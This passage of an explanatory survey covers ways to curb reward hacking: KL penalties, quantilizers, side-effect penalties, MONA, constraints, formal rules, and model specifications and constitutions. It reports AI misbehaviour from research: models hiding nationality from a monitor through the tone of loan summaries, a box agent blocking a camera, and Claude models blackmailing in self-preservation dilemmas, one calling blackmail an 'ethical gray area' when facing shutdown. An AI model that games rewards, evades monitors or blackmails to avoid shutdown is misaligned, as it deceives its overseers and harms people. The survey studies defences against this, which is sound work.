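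The penalty also works badly when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that some policies can then earn a very high written reward without gaining any true reward, even though they barely differ from the starting policy.

### A reference policy that only imitates people

The reference policy is often a model that has learned to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, but their imitator takes it once in a thousand times. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it, but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

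An imitator has good reason to assign some probability to things people would never do. After an event that appears nowhere in its training records, those records fit equally well with the hypothesis that people would carry on as usual and the hypothesis that they would do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If a program for the second hypothesis needs $\Delta$ more bits than one for the first, an ideal Bayesian imitator still gives it about $2^{-\Delta}$ times as much probability. The agent can therefore switch to maximising reward while adding only roughly $\Delta$ bits in total to its KL divergence from the imitator. $\Delta$ can be small if the reward and the new event are both simple to describe.

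More training data hardly helps. With more data, the agent has to wait for a more complicated surprise, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest surprise that hasn't happened yet grows extremely slowly.

They tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. It had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because a silent student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both had fallen silent, staying silent used very little of the budget. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the original model's teaching better than the agent's 84.7% of the time with the 10-nat budget and 88.7% of the time with the 20-nat budget.

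If total divergence is limited to 10 nats, an agent can always do something only if the reference model does it at least once in $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent like this even once in 22,000 conversations, so the reference model, which imitates teachers, probably made silence more likely than it really is. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per word was lower. They therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence, not the average per word.

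The experiment was small and used a much weaker model than today's. Six agents remained after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little. The results support the claim that an agent can exploit the probability that an imitator assigns to simple behaviour. They don't establish that the highest-reward strategies are generally simple, which is also necessary for the full argument.

### An imitator that asks for help

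Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ of plausible models of the person and gives each action $a$ the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it after the history $h$:

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a \mid h)$$

Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.6 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.3. If any plausible model gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes it.

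If the set contains an accurate model of the person, any policy within a given KL distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the person. Requests for help become rare over time, but someone has to be available to answer them. Nobody yet knows how to compute even a good approximation of the imitator for a large model. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, since all the networks might miss the same possibility.

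### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution $D$ of actions, such as those people usually take. It ranks the actions by the written reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Apart from a correction at the cut-off, the probability of an action is

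$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $D$. With $q = 0.1$, a harm with a probability of one in a million rises to at most one in 100,000, however badly the reward misjudges it. Picking the best of 10 answers has the same limit, because it gives each answer at most 10 chances to appear.

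A KL budget protects against rare disasters much less than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats from $D$. But another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million harm to about 20%, because KL divergence is an average over everything the policy does.

The quantilizer's guarantee can still be expensive. Let $k$ be the average hidden cost of actions under $D$, meaning the harm that the written reward $U$ leaves out. If the omissions can only make things worse, the true value $U^*$ satisfies

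$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, the hidden cost could be as high as 10. Plain imitation has a hidden cost of 1, so the quantilizer has the better guarantee only if it raises the written reward by more than 9.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that the quantilizer loses this advantage if the reward can also underrate good actions without limit, in which case plain imitation has the best guarantee. Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. The quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three tasks, but clearly beat imitation in only one, where a one-legged robot had to hop forward but the written reward was for leaning forward. They did slightly worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game,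 the only task where the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes an exact quantilizer, whereas these networks learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

The designer also has to find a suitable $D$. Taylor and colleagues point out that a random action from $D$ must be safe, while a random action from its top 1% must be good enough to solve the task. For a problem nobody has solved, such as curing a disease, a $D$ based on human behaviour may satisfy only the first condition. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter says it is an open problem how to train a quantilizer at all.

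### Penalties for side effects

Other methods compare what an agent does to the world with a *baseline*, usually some version of the world without its interference. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. If $s_t$ is the current state and $b_t$ the baseline state, the penalty is

$$d(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\rho(b_t, s) - \rho(s_t, s),\, 0\big)$$

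Here $S$ is the set of all states, and $\rho(x, s)$ is close to 1 if the agent can quickly get from $x$ to $s$ and 0 if it can't get there at all. Suppose a robot can gain 2 points by taking a short cut that breaks a vase, and the vase is intact in half of all states. Those states then become unreachable, so the penalty is about 0.5. If the designer multiplies the penalty by 10, it rises to about 5 points, which is more than the robot gains from the short cut, so the robot goes around the vase.

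*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alex Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue $n$ other goals. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

where $Q_i$ is how much of goal $i$ the agent could still achieve and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages an agent from acquiring more power than its task requires. In simple simulations, it prevented side effects even when the other goals were random.

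The choice of baseline creates its own incentives.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world when the agent started | The agent stops changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a person eating their lunch |
| The world if the agent had never acted | An agent paid to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt collects its reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks as it would have done |
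| The world if the agent did nothing from now on | The agent has no reason to repair damage it has already done |

A penalty may also count the purpose of the task as a side effect. In an example from Taylor and colleagues, a system builds a house for someone while trying to change little else. Living in the house would change the owner's life for years, so the system might reduce its penalty by keeping the owner out. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting effects that follow from achieving the goal. But a collapse caused by poor design also follows from building the house, so it would be exempt too. They recommend asking the operator about likely effects, which works for effects the system can predict and explain.

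### Discounting uncertain rewards

An agent could instead trust its reward less wherever the reward is uncertain. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores each action by

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average value estimate from several learned models, $\sigma_m$ is how much those models disagree, and $\sigma_h$ is how much human raters disagree. The designer chooses $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If the uncertainty terms in the denominator add up to 3, an action with an estimated value of 10 scores only 2.5, less than a certain value of 4.

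Singha tested the method on a 10-by-10 grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward. In the last 100 episodes of training, an ordinary agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, compared with 274 for an agent using the new method, a reduction of 93.6%. The average reward was about 166 for the ordinary agent and 1.2 for the new one. Some of this drop was intended, because the traps had supplied much of the ordinary agent's reward. But reaching the goal earned 10, so an average of 1.2 is little evidence that the new agent performed the intended task. The experiment also used simulated human raters.

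Disagreement is only a proxy for error. If every rater fails to check sources, they will all agree that an answer with invented sources is good, and the method won't discount it. The formula also raises the score of uncertain actions when their estimated values are negative. An action with an estimated value of $-10$ and uncertainty terms of 4 scores $-2$, so the agent would choose it over one that is certain to be worth $-3$. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers an action's score covers only positive values.

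### Training for the worst plausible reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's bound for correlated proxies, described earlier, suggests another kind of pessimism. Their own method trains on the proxy with a penalty for visiting different situations from the base policy. Liu and colleagues instead train against the worst reward that is still compatible with the proxy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R \in \mathcal{R}_r}\; J_R(\pi)$$

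The set $\mathcal{R}_r$ contains every reward with a fixed mean and spread whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ under the base policy. The inner minimum has an exact solution, the lower bound on true reward given earlier, so training raises that bound directly.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering gridworld, and a language model trained on a learned reward. Their method had better worst-case results and remained competitive on the true reward. For traffic and the pandemic, they also drew 1,000 possible rewards at each of several correlations, and their policies generally had higher and steadier averages.

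Part of the improvement came from better measurement. Both methods use a network to estimate how far the agent has strayed from the base policy, and the original version trained this network too little. Training it more thoroughly also improved the older method and kept the agent out of many situations the base policy never visited. The worst plausible reward in those situations has no lower limit, and Liu and colleagues excluded runs that reached them when calculating worst-case scores.

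The designer must also choose $r$ without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing it. If the set of rewards is too broad, it includes absurd ones, and guarding against them makes the agent overcautious. Restricting the set to weighted sums of known features helps, but the advantage shrinks when the true reward depends on a feature that isn't on the list.

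### Short horizons and approved steps

Some reward hacks need an early action that pays off only later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for these by training each action only on its own immediate reward and an overseer's approval. Instead of the discounted return, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) maximises

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

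The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

In one simulation, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees the first box go in. By blocking the camera with one box, the agent can push both in and earn 2 points. With ordinary training, the agent learned to do this because the extra point outweighed the penalty for the extra steps. With MONA, blocking the camera earned neither immediate reward nor approval, so the agent didn't learn it.

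Farquhar and colleagues also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on two tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. After ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests and poor code. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but clearly higher on separate, thorough tests.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made its decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. Its summary for a Welsh teacher who earned \$61,468 and spent \$61,113 cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while its summary for an otherwise identical English applicant cited "very little disposable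 income". The monitor found almost nothing to penalise. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its decisions.

The approval must not depend on real outcomes. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned. MONA also can't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that hard-codes the answers the tests expect or an explanation that misleads the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as an overseer can judge accurately, and combining MONA with better ways of judging single steps.

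### Accumulated harm and pressure to loosen the limits

A limit on each action may not be enough when an agent takes many. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, an agent that takes 100,000 independent actions has a 63% chance of causing at least one. People with a risk of one in a million per action would have about a 10% chance over the same number of actions. The risk can increase even more for sequences of actions, because a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ that chooses afresh at every step can make a particular series of six actions up to a million times as likely. Choosing once among whole plans can limit the factor to 10, but the designer then needs a trusted distribution of such plans.

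These methods can also prevent an agent from doing something better than people would have thought of. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would not have approved it. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so preventing the move would not have made AlphaGo safer. Where the reward may be wrong, an overseer often can't tell a brilliant move from a harmful one, and it may be worth giving up both. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for existing systems and recommended better monitoring first.

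Developers will be tempted to loosen any limit that holds back a measured score, especially if their competitors do. In the table of KL penalties, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 improves the average score from 0.83 to 1.08, while the true value falls from 0.75 to 0.46. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ by the score will keep raising it. To notice the fall, somebody has to measure something else, and this reveals only the faults they think to check. For example, a check of the sources in 100 answers would find about 1 answer with invented sources at $\lambda = 1$ and about 8 at $\lambda = 2$.

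## Constraints, formal rules and written principles

Keeping an agent close to familiar behaviour restricts it without naming any particular harm. Designers can also state directly what must not happen, in mathematics or in ordinary language. Mathematical rules can come with guarantees, but designers have to express each concern as something a computer can measure. Rules in ordinary language cover far more, though a model has to interpret them in each case.

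### A limit on cost

A *constrained decision problem* keeps two totals for each policy $\pi$, an expected reward $J_R(\pi)$ and an expected cost $J_C(\pi)$. The agent maximises the first while keeping the second below a limit $d$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The taxi company from an earlier example wants a crash risk of at most 1% a day. Plan A earns 50 with no risk, and plan B earns 100 with a 2% risk. The best policy under the constraint is to use plan B on a random half of the days, which on average earns 75 with a 1% risk.

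No fixed penalty for crashes makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty of 2,500, plan B is worth $100 - 0.02 \times 2{,}500 = 50$, the same as plan A, so every mixture of the two scores equally well. The agent always chooses B if the penalty is slightly smaller and A if it is slightly larger. A common training method therefore keeps adjusting the penalty, raising it while the crash rate is above the limit and lowering it while the rate is below.

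The company doesn't have to put a monetary value on a crash, which self-driving car researchers have often set far too low. But it does have to decide what the limit applies to. If the limit means that no single day may carry a risk above 1%, the agent can never use plan B, and the best policy earns 50. The company also has to choose the right measure of crashes. If it counts only those that the car's own software reports, a policy that stops the reports will meet the limit.

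### A safety test with a stated confidence

In 2019 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed *Seldonian algorithms*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. These return a solution only if it passes a statistical safety test. The user writes a function $g$ that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, such as the crash rate minus 0.01, and chooses a tolerable probability of error, $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is what the algorithm returns when it is given the data $D$, it must satisfy

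$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

A typical algorithm of this kind splits its data in two. It uses the first part to find a promising candidate and the second to calculate how large $g$ could plausibly be for that candidate. If the result is above zero, the algorithm reports that it found no solution, which is an acceptable output.

Suppose the taxi company wants 95% confidence, and each day of test driving carries the same independent risk. The probability that a policy with a 1% daily risk gets through $n$ days without a crash is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at 299 days. A candidate can therefore pass with no crashes in 299 days, or with at most one crash in 473 days if the company chooses that test beforehand. Even a policy with half the permitted risk would fail the 299-day test about 78% of the time, and the company would get no solution. For a limit of one crash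 in a million days, a candidate would need about three million days without a crash.

The 95% applies to the algorithm as a whole, not to each solution it returns. If every candidate is slightly too dangerous, up to 5% will still pass, and all of those will be unsafe. Engineers who keep submitting candidates until one passes therefore lose the guarantee. With 20 unsafe candidates and a separate test for each, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Whoever writes the rule must also supply test data that resemble the conditions in which the system will work, which is hardest when the agent's own actions change those conditions.

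### Rules about order and time

Some rules concern the order of events, which a total cost doesn't capture. *Linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, expresses such rules with symbols like $\Diamond$ for "eventually" and $\Box$ for "always". A taxi that has to pick up a passenger, then drop them off, and never crash has the task

$$\Diamond(\text{pick up} \wedge \Diamond\,\text{drop off}) \;\wedge\; \Box\,\neg\,\text{crash}$$

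A program can translate this formula into a chart with four states: no passenger yet, passenger on board, delivered, and crashed. The designer adds the chart's current state to the agent's observations and rewards the agent for reaching "delivered" and staying there. The added state gives the agent the kind of memory that the robot in the two-room puzzle lacked.

Designers can also use such a rule to build a *shield*, a separate program that blocks any action that could lead to a violation. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described this method for reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield prevents violations both during and after training, provided that its model of the environment covers everything that can happen.

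The writer has to be extremely literal. Take the rule that whenever somebody calls, a taxi eventually arrives:

$$\Box(\text{call} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{arrive})$$

The rule "whenever a customer calls, a taxi eventually arrives" needs a deadline, because a taxi that arrives a year later satisfies it. Even with a deadline, a company can satisfy the rule by unplugging its telephone so that nobody can call. Rules without deadlines are also hard for an agent to learn to follow. In 2021, Cambridge Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a limited number of trials unless a fixed number of steps is enough to determine whether the agent has kept the rule.

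### Model specifications and constitutions

Developers of language models describe the behaviour they want in documents called *model specifications* or *constitutions*, because nobody knows how to write "be tactful but honest" in temporal logic. Companies around the world now publish these documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find little independent guidance on how to write one.

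OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Model Spec's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

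The Spec still has a "chain of command" for settling conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the version before October, explains that each rule and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the one with more authority. No user can override a hard rule, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. Users can override defaults, so a model that normally avoids insults may insult a user who asks for it. For cases in between, the Spec lists considerations. For example, an agent that might cause side effects should prefer reversible actions and keep them in proportion to the task, but weigh this against finishing quickly.

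OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that aim autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people would dislike the result. Much of what OpenAI asks of a model therefore concerns how it acts instead of the outcomes it brings about.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026, replacing one from May 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the older guidelines to new situations. The new document is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude itself, as Mor, Abend and colleagues explain in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its Spec mainly for people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers the general-access models but not some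 that the company builds for specialised uses.

### From a document to a training signal

Publishing a document doesn't change how a model behaves. Developers first have to turn the text into training examples or scores.

In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model answers a question, uses a principle to criticise its answer, and then rewrites the answer. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. A model can also pick which of two answers better fits the principle, and these choices can replace people's choices in training a reward model. Anthropic uses its new constitution to create training data and to rank responses, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026).

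Another method uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each. A second model checks an answer against the list. If $s_i$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the number of points, the reward is

$$r = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and a rubric gives the answer 5 points for warning about a known interaction, 3 for asking what else the user takes, and 2 for suggesting a pharmacist. An answer that does all this but also invents a second interaction still scores 10, because no criterion penalises false information. A rubric makes it easier for people to see why an answer scored well, but the score is still a proxy for the answer's quality.

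A third approach trains a model to reason about the text. In *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model receives a request together with the relevant rules and writes out how they apply before it answers. A judge model, which is also given the rules, selects the best examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. Finally, they train it further with reinforcement learning, using a judge model to supply the reward.

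In each method, the objective is a model's interpretation of the document. If that model misinterprets a principle, training will reinforce the error. According to OpenAI, its models also fall short of the Spec because training can lag behind a new version, can't cover every situation, and sometimes produces the right answers for the wrong reasons, which can lead to misgeneralisation.

### Conflicts and gaps

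A document can also have faults of its own. To look for them, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They had language models write requests in which two of these values conflicted. In one, a user who is about to meet the company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve its computing costs. The researchers collected over 410,000 such requests and gave them to 12 models.

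The researchers measured how far the models' answers differed, reasoning that unclear guidance leads models to answer differently. They also checked the five OpenAI models' answers against the company's Model Spec. Three language models judged these answers, and an answer failed if most of the judges considered it a violation or couldn't decide.

| Requests (1,000 of each) | All five models passed | All five models failed |
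|---|---|---|
| Picked at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| All 12 models disagreed strongly | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| The five OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

When five models give very different answers and all of them fail, there may be no right answer under the rules. Zhang and colleagues found that the Spec directly contradicted itself in some of these cases. It required models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid helping with harm. If a request could serve either research or an attack, and its subject wasn't on the list of forbidden subjects, a model broke one of these principles whether it helped or refused.

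In other cases the rules were too vague to separate good answers from poor ones. For example, a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build weapons for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, and all of them passed, even though only some suggested other ways to stay safe.

The judges also disagreed often, with any two giving the same verdict on between 68% and 77% of answers. In one case, a parent had asked for a school science course that would prepare a child for college but leave out evolution and climate change. One judge passed the course because nothing in it was false, while another failed it because omitting two well-established theories made it inaccurate. A developer who used either judge to supply a training reward would be deciding whether omissions can make an answer inaccurate, perhaps without noticing.

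These figures don't show how often the Spec fails in everyday use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. The five models may also have failed together only because OpenAI had trained them all to make the same mistake. The results concern a version of the Spec that OpenAI has since replaced. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many examples in the October version have obvious answers and so give little guidance on the hard cases, where the stress tests found most of the problems.

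### Training on reasons

Even a consistent document would be of little use if a model followed it only in situations like those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of teaching Claude models to behave well in situations that training hadn't covered. The main tests were fictional dilemmas in which an agent could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of runs.

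The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the agent behaved well, but this lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then produced new examples using extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The agent resisted temptation in both sets of examples, but in the second it also explained why, and training on that set lowered the rate to about 3%.

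The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user, rather than an agent, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data brought the rate to roughly 1%, as did about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour.

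Claude wrote these conversations in several steps. The last was to reread each one alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better. When the researchers left out this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs. The experiment doesn't show whether the text of the constitution made the difference or whether any careful second draft would have helped.

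The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence that reasons transfer further than examples of correct behaviour alone. But the experiments used older models and few tests, and Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Good test results can also be misleading. After training on dilemmas like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

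Seven months later a colleague at Anthropic was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AIs had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Both accounts can be true, because one method can transfer further than another and still not far enough. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement rather than a measurement, but it draws on Anthropic's experience with newer models in a wider range of situations.

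### Goals as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract with an employee. A complete contract would fix the pay for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes effort, and a court can't check some of the things that matter. For example, an agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday for \$200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible answer to every possible input.

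This research implies that designers should sometimes reward a measurable result less, or not at all. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if it is also to cooperate with other drivers, because cooperation is hard to score.

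Human contracts are incomplete, but they work because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays someone for each box they carry across a room, and a vase appears in the way. A robot rewarded on the same terms would knock the vase over. A person would walk around it, knowing that they might have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also have to draw on norms from outside the written reward. They don't propose a fixed list of norms, which would be as incomplete as the contract. For example, breaking the vase wouldn't matter if the boxes held equipment for badly injured patients.

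In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) argues that law is the best source for these missing terms. Legislators can't foresee every case either, so legal systems have developed broad standards and ways to apply them to new situations. In a democracy, law also has an authority that the ethical views of a company's staff lack. Nay admits that law partly reflects who has held political power. Law also leaves many gaps, since it is usually legal to flatter people or give them lazy advice.

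In 2018 the hard part seemed to be giving a machine any access to human norms. Current language models have learned a great deal about law and custom from text, and they could easily explain why the vase matters. Whether they will act on this knowledge is less certain. Clearer wording was enough in the chess experiment, but the agents that copied each other's cheating did so despite an explicit ban. An employee who ignores an implied term also risks a penalty, while a deployed model has no wages or reputation of its own to lose.

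### Rules and judgement

OpenAI makes a good case for explicit rules. When a model does something surprising, users can look up whether the company intended it. Critics can object to a particular rule, and the company has to change the text openly if it changes its mind. More intelligent models would still need rules, because intelligence can't settle which of two values should give way when people disagree. A model also rarely has information about who it is talking to or what other safeguards exist, so it may lack the facts to decide well even if its judgement is excellent.

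Discretion can also let a system justify making an exception. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues published, a model facing shutdown described blackmail as an "ethical gray area" and then favoured it because the stakes were high. A firm rule against blackmail would make this argument less likely to succeed, whether it came from the model or a user.

The best argument for judgement is that rules can't anticipate every case, and a system that knows only the rule can't tell what to do in the cases it misses. A ban on medical advice, for example, might stop a model from telling someone with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* said that models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. The experiments with ethical advice support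 this view, because examples of correct behaviour without reasons transferred poorly even to similar dilemmas.

A rough calculation shows where each works better. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which breaking a rule would be right, and $q$ the share in which a system using its own judgement would break it wrongly. Let $c_{\text{keep}}$ and $c_{\text{break}}$ be the costs of these two mistakes. The rule is the better choice if

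$$p \times c_{\text{keep}} < q \times c_{\text{break}}$$

Suppose an exception to a rule would be right in 10% of cases, and a system using its own judgement would make a wrong exception in 0.1%. If missing a right exception and making a wrong one are equally harmful, judgement is much better. If a wrong exception is 1,000 times as harmful, the rule is better, with an expected harm of 0.1 per case against 1 for judgement. A rule is clearly right for help with biological weapons, because exceptions are almost never right and a wrong one would do enormous harm. Judgement is better for the tone of a reply, because exceptions are common and mistakes do little harm.

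Anthropic and OpenAI both combine fixed rules with principles that guide judgement. Anthropic moved from fixed rules towards principles but kept some hard constraints, including one against helping with biological weapons. OpenAI kept its hard rules and added more guidance on judgement.

A hard constraint in such a document is weaker than one in a shield because the model learns it through training, like the rest of the text, and may still break it. Developers can add a separate filter that blocks forbidden subjects regardless of how the model would have answered, as Anthropic did for biological risks with Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues found that this filter also blocked a request for a study plan in synthetic biology.

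## Training predictors instead of agents

Rules and constitutions are meant to control a system that acts. Some researchers would instead train a system to estimate how likely statements are to be true, and let people or separate software decide what to do with the estimates. The system would succeed by giving accurate probabilities, regardless of what happened afterwards.

### Tools, oracles and the demand for agents

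In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people who worried about superintelligent agents had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps works out a good route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. Karnofsky thought a very capable "tool AI" could do the same with a plan for curing a disease. Yudkowsky replied that such a plan would have far too many consequences to display, so the tool would have to pick out the ones people care about, which is much of the original problem.

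An *oracle* is a system that only answers questions, but it can still affect the world because people act on its answers. If its objective is to be right as often as possible in the long run, it could raise its score by making the world easier to predict. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed removing this incentive by hiding some answers from everyone and scoring the oracle only on those, since an answer that nobody reads can't affect whether it comes true.

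The writer Gwern Branwen raised another objection in 2016, arguing that agents would beat tools in the market because they don't wait for a person to approve each step. He also argued that agents would learn better because they can choose which data to collect. His prediction about the market looks right so far. Even Yoshua Bengio, a leading advocate of non-agentic AI, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that agents with goals are what the world is "demanding and building".

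The second advantage may be smaller than it seems. AlphaFold2 achieved a great deal without choosing any actions, and a predictor can also help people choose experiments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes ranking experiments by how much they should reduce uncertainty. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which they predict opposite results provides one bit of information, enough to decide between them, while one for which they predict the same result provides none. Scientists can then decide whether to run each experiment.

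### Which parts of agency to restrict

Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI.

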